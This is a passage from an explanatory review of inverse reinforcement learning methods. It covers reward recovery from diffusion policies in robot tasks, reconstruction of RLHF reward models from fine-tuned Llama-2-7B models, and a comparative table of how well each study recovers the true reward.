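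They start with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into actions like the demonstrator's by removing the noise in small steps. To do this, it has to learn in which direction a small change to an action would make the demonstrator more likely to take it. In other words, it learns the gradient of ln π(a | s) with respect to the action. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and V doesn't depend on the action, so this is also the gradient of Q. The rest takes three stages:

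1. Train a Q network to have these gradients, and estimate V from it.
2. Choose an offset b(s) to add to Q and V in each state, since the gradients don't determine it.
3. Train a reward network to output Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

The offset is the same unknown function of the states that Cao and colleagues found in every soft-optimal policy. Chen and colleagues choose it mainly by keeping the resulting rewards small and by requiring Q to be zero in states where the task has ended.

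A simplified version of this rule works well on the four-state line. Among all potentials that are zero at the goal, it chooses the one that minimises the sum of squared rewards over all eight possible moves. The resulting reward is 0.06 for reaching the goal and between −0.12 and −0.07 for every other move, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.97. But if the data contained only the three forward moves, the rule would give each of them a reward of 0, which would not distinguish reaching the goal from the other moves. The rule therefore needs data from outside the demonstrations, which Chen and colleagues get from a reference policy, such as one that acts at random.

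They tested the method on six tasks. In three mazes and a simulated kitchen, they trained a new policy on the finished reward, then measured how often it reached the goal in the mazes and how many subtasks it completed in the kitchen. For Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, and for a robot hand that manipulates a pen, they tested only whether the reward could distinguish good paths from bad ones. For all six tasks, they also calculated the reward's Pearson correlation with the true reward and its Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the values. The correlations below are averages over five runs.

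| Task | Test of usefulness | Pearson / Spearman, loop-free | Pearson / Spearman, adversarial IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | Success of new policy: 98% | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.65 / 0.86 |
| Medium maze | Success of new policy: 39% | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.74 |
| Large maze | Success of new policy: 31% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Kitchen | Subtasks completed by new policy | 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.44 / 0.63 |
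| Push-T | Sorting good paths from bad | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.69 / 0.74 |
| Pen | Sorting good paths from bad | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.71 |

The loop-free method had a higher Pearson correlation than all eight other methods on five of the six tasks. It was also usually two to three times as fast as the fastest alternative.

In the mazes, a recovered reward's correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of behaviour. The Pearson correlations were almost the same for the U-shaped and large mazes, 0.83 and 0.84, but new policies trained on the recovered rewards reached the goal 98% of the time in the U-shaped maze and 31% in the large one. A small error may do more harm in a large maze, where the agent has to make many correct decisions in a row. Another possible explanation is that the reward was good but the policy training failed.

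Harmless shaping may also have lowered these correlations, because the reward network receives the action and Chen and colleagues compared the raw values.

The results also depended on the margin used in the first stage, which sets how much higher the demonstrated action's Q must be than that of slightly altered actions. In the U-shaped maze, the success rate was 98% with a margin of 1, but 57% with 0.5 and 61% with 2. Someone who didn't know what the demonstrator wanted couldn't use success rates to choose the margin. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that demonstrations alone can't separate the reward from an unknown reference policy, and the choice of reference policy changed the results in their tests on simulated robots.

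### Reconstructing the reward behind a language model

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and developers train the language model to get high scores without moving too far from its starting point. An IRL method can treat the fine-tuned model as the demonstrator and try to recover the reward model's scores. If the experimenter chose the reward model, they know the true reward.

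Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, did this in February 2026 with five published reward models. The starting point was Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, and they repeated each experiment with three random seeds. They assume that fine-tuning changes the probability of a response y to a prompt x from π₀ to

π_E(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. This is the maximum entropy model with π₀ as the reference. A response's reward, divided by β, is therefore the logarithm of how much more likely fine-tuning made it, plus a constant for the prompt.

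Calculating Z(x) would take a sum over every possible response. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by showing the reward network one response from the fine-tuned model and four from the original, and training it to pick out the first. Suppose there are only two candidates. Fine-tuning raised the probability of one from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowered that of the other from 0.2 to 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the first is the fine-tuned model's is

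(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 89%.

The ratios 0.4/0.1 = 4 and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 alone give the same answer, since 4/(4 + 0.5) = 89%. Any constant that multiplies both ratios cancels, so Z(x) doesn't affect the result. The network learns scores whose exponentials have these proportions, here ln 4 = 1.39 and ln 0.5 = −0.69.

Recovering a reward from a language model is in one respect easier than recovering one from a maze. The reward scores a whole response, so there are no intermediate steps between which shaping could move it. The data therefore determine the reward except for its scale and a constant for each prompt. That constant doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but it can affect a correlation computed across prompts.

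The reconstructed rewards agreed well with the true ones:

| Measure | Lowest to highest of the five reward models |
|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.86 to 0.91 |
| Pairs of responses ranked correctly | 83.8% to 87.8% |
| Overlap between the two top tenths of responses | 88.9% to 93.2% |

The introduction reports a Spearman correlation of at least 0.89 for every reward model, but the paper's table shows a correlation that high for only one. The reconstructed reward still ranks about one pair in seven in the wrong order.

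Beigi and colleagues also ran a version of the fresh-policy test. They fine-tuned the original model again, this time on the reconstructed reward, and scored the new model with the true reward. The average true reward was 2.15 before fine-tuning, 4.55 for the target model they were trying to match, and 4.41 for the new model. The reconstructed reward therefore produced about 94% of the gain, slightly less than the 96–99% stated in the paper's text. Imitating the target model's responses produced 68%. When GPT-4 compared responses from the two models, it preferred the new model's 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

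The new model's distribution of responses was further from the target than one would expect from these scores, because two models can earn similar rewards with different responses. Retraining reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target by only about half, from 0.046 before fine-tuning to 0.024.

These experiments also varied the size of the reward network. The Spearman correlation was 0.78 with 24 million parameters, 0.85 with 46 million, and 0.89 with either 98 or 210 million. Beigi and colleagues conclude that beyond about 100 million parameters, recovery is limited by the information in the behaviour, not by the network. Similarly, the correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 sets of responses to 0.89 with 50,000, but 100,000 gave no further improvement. The experiments varied network size and the number of examples separately, so a larger network might still benefit from more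 data. The correlation might also have levelled off because the fine-tuned models don't quite follow the assumed formula, since real training stops before it reaches the optimum.

The method learns only from responses that one of the two models tends to give. A policy that optimised the reconstructed reward for longer, or under weaker constraints, could find very different responses, and the network's scores for those would be unreliable. The retraining test used the same settings as the original fine-tuning, so it stayed close to the data.

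### Comparing the evidence

The studies measured such different things that their scores can't be ranked. Training a new policy on the finished reward is the most demanding test of its usefulness, and comparing that reward with the true one is the most direct test of recovery. Only the teams of Fu, Chen and Beigi ran both tests, and Fu's team compared the learned and true rewards only by eye.

| Study | Input to the reward | True reward known? | Test | Result | What it licenses |
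|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn and colleagues, real robot | Gripper position and speed, plus camera features for pouring | No | Success of new policies on the frozen reward | Dish 100%, pouring 34% | The dish reward is usable in new positions; the pouring reward is unreliable |
| Fu and colleagues, 16 states | State | Yes | Plot, and policies under new transitions | Matched the true reward up to a constant | Recovery of a very simple reward |
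| Fu and colleagues, maze and Ant | State | Yes | True return of new policies after a change | Nearly equal to the true reward in the maze, 41% of its return on Ant | The reward transfers to these two changes |
| Tucker and colleagues | Screen images | Yes | Game score of the policy trained alongside | Near the demonstrator on Catcher, far below on Enduro | Imitation in a simple game |
| Wulfmeier, driving | Maps of the surroundings | No | Match with routes people drove | No score for the reward is possible | Prediction of similar routes |
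| Chen and colleagues | State and action | Yes | Correlation; success in mazes and kitchen; sorting of paths in Push-T and pen | Pearson 0.67 to 0.84; maze success 31% to 98% | Partial recovery, enough for a small maze |
| Beigi and colleagues | Prompt and response | Yes | Correlation, and true reward after retraining | Pearson 0.86 to 0.91; about 94% of the gain | Good recovery for responses like those the two models give |
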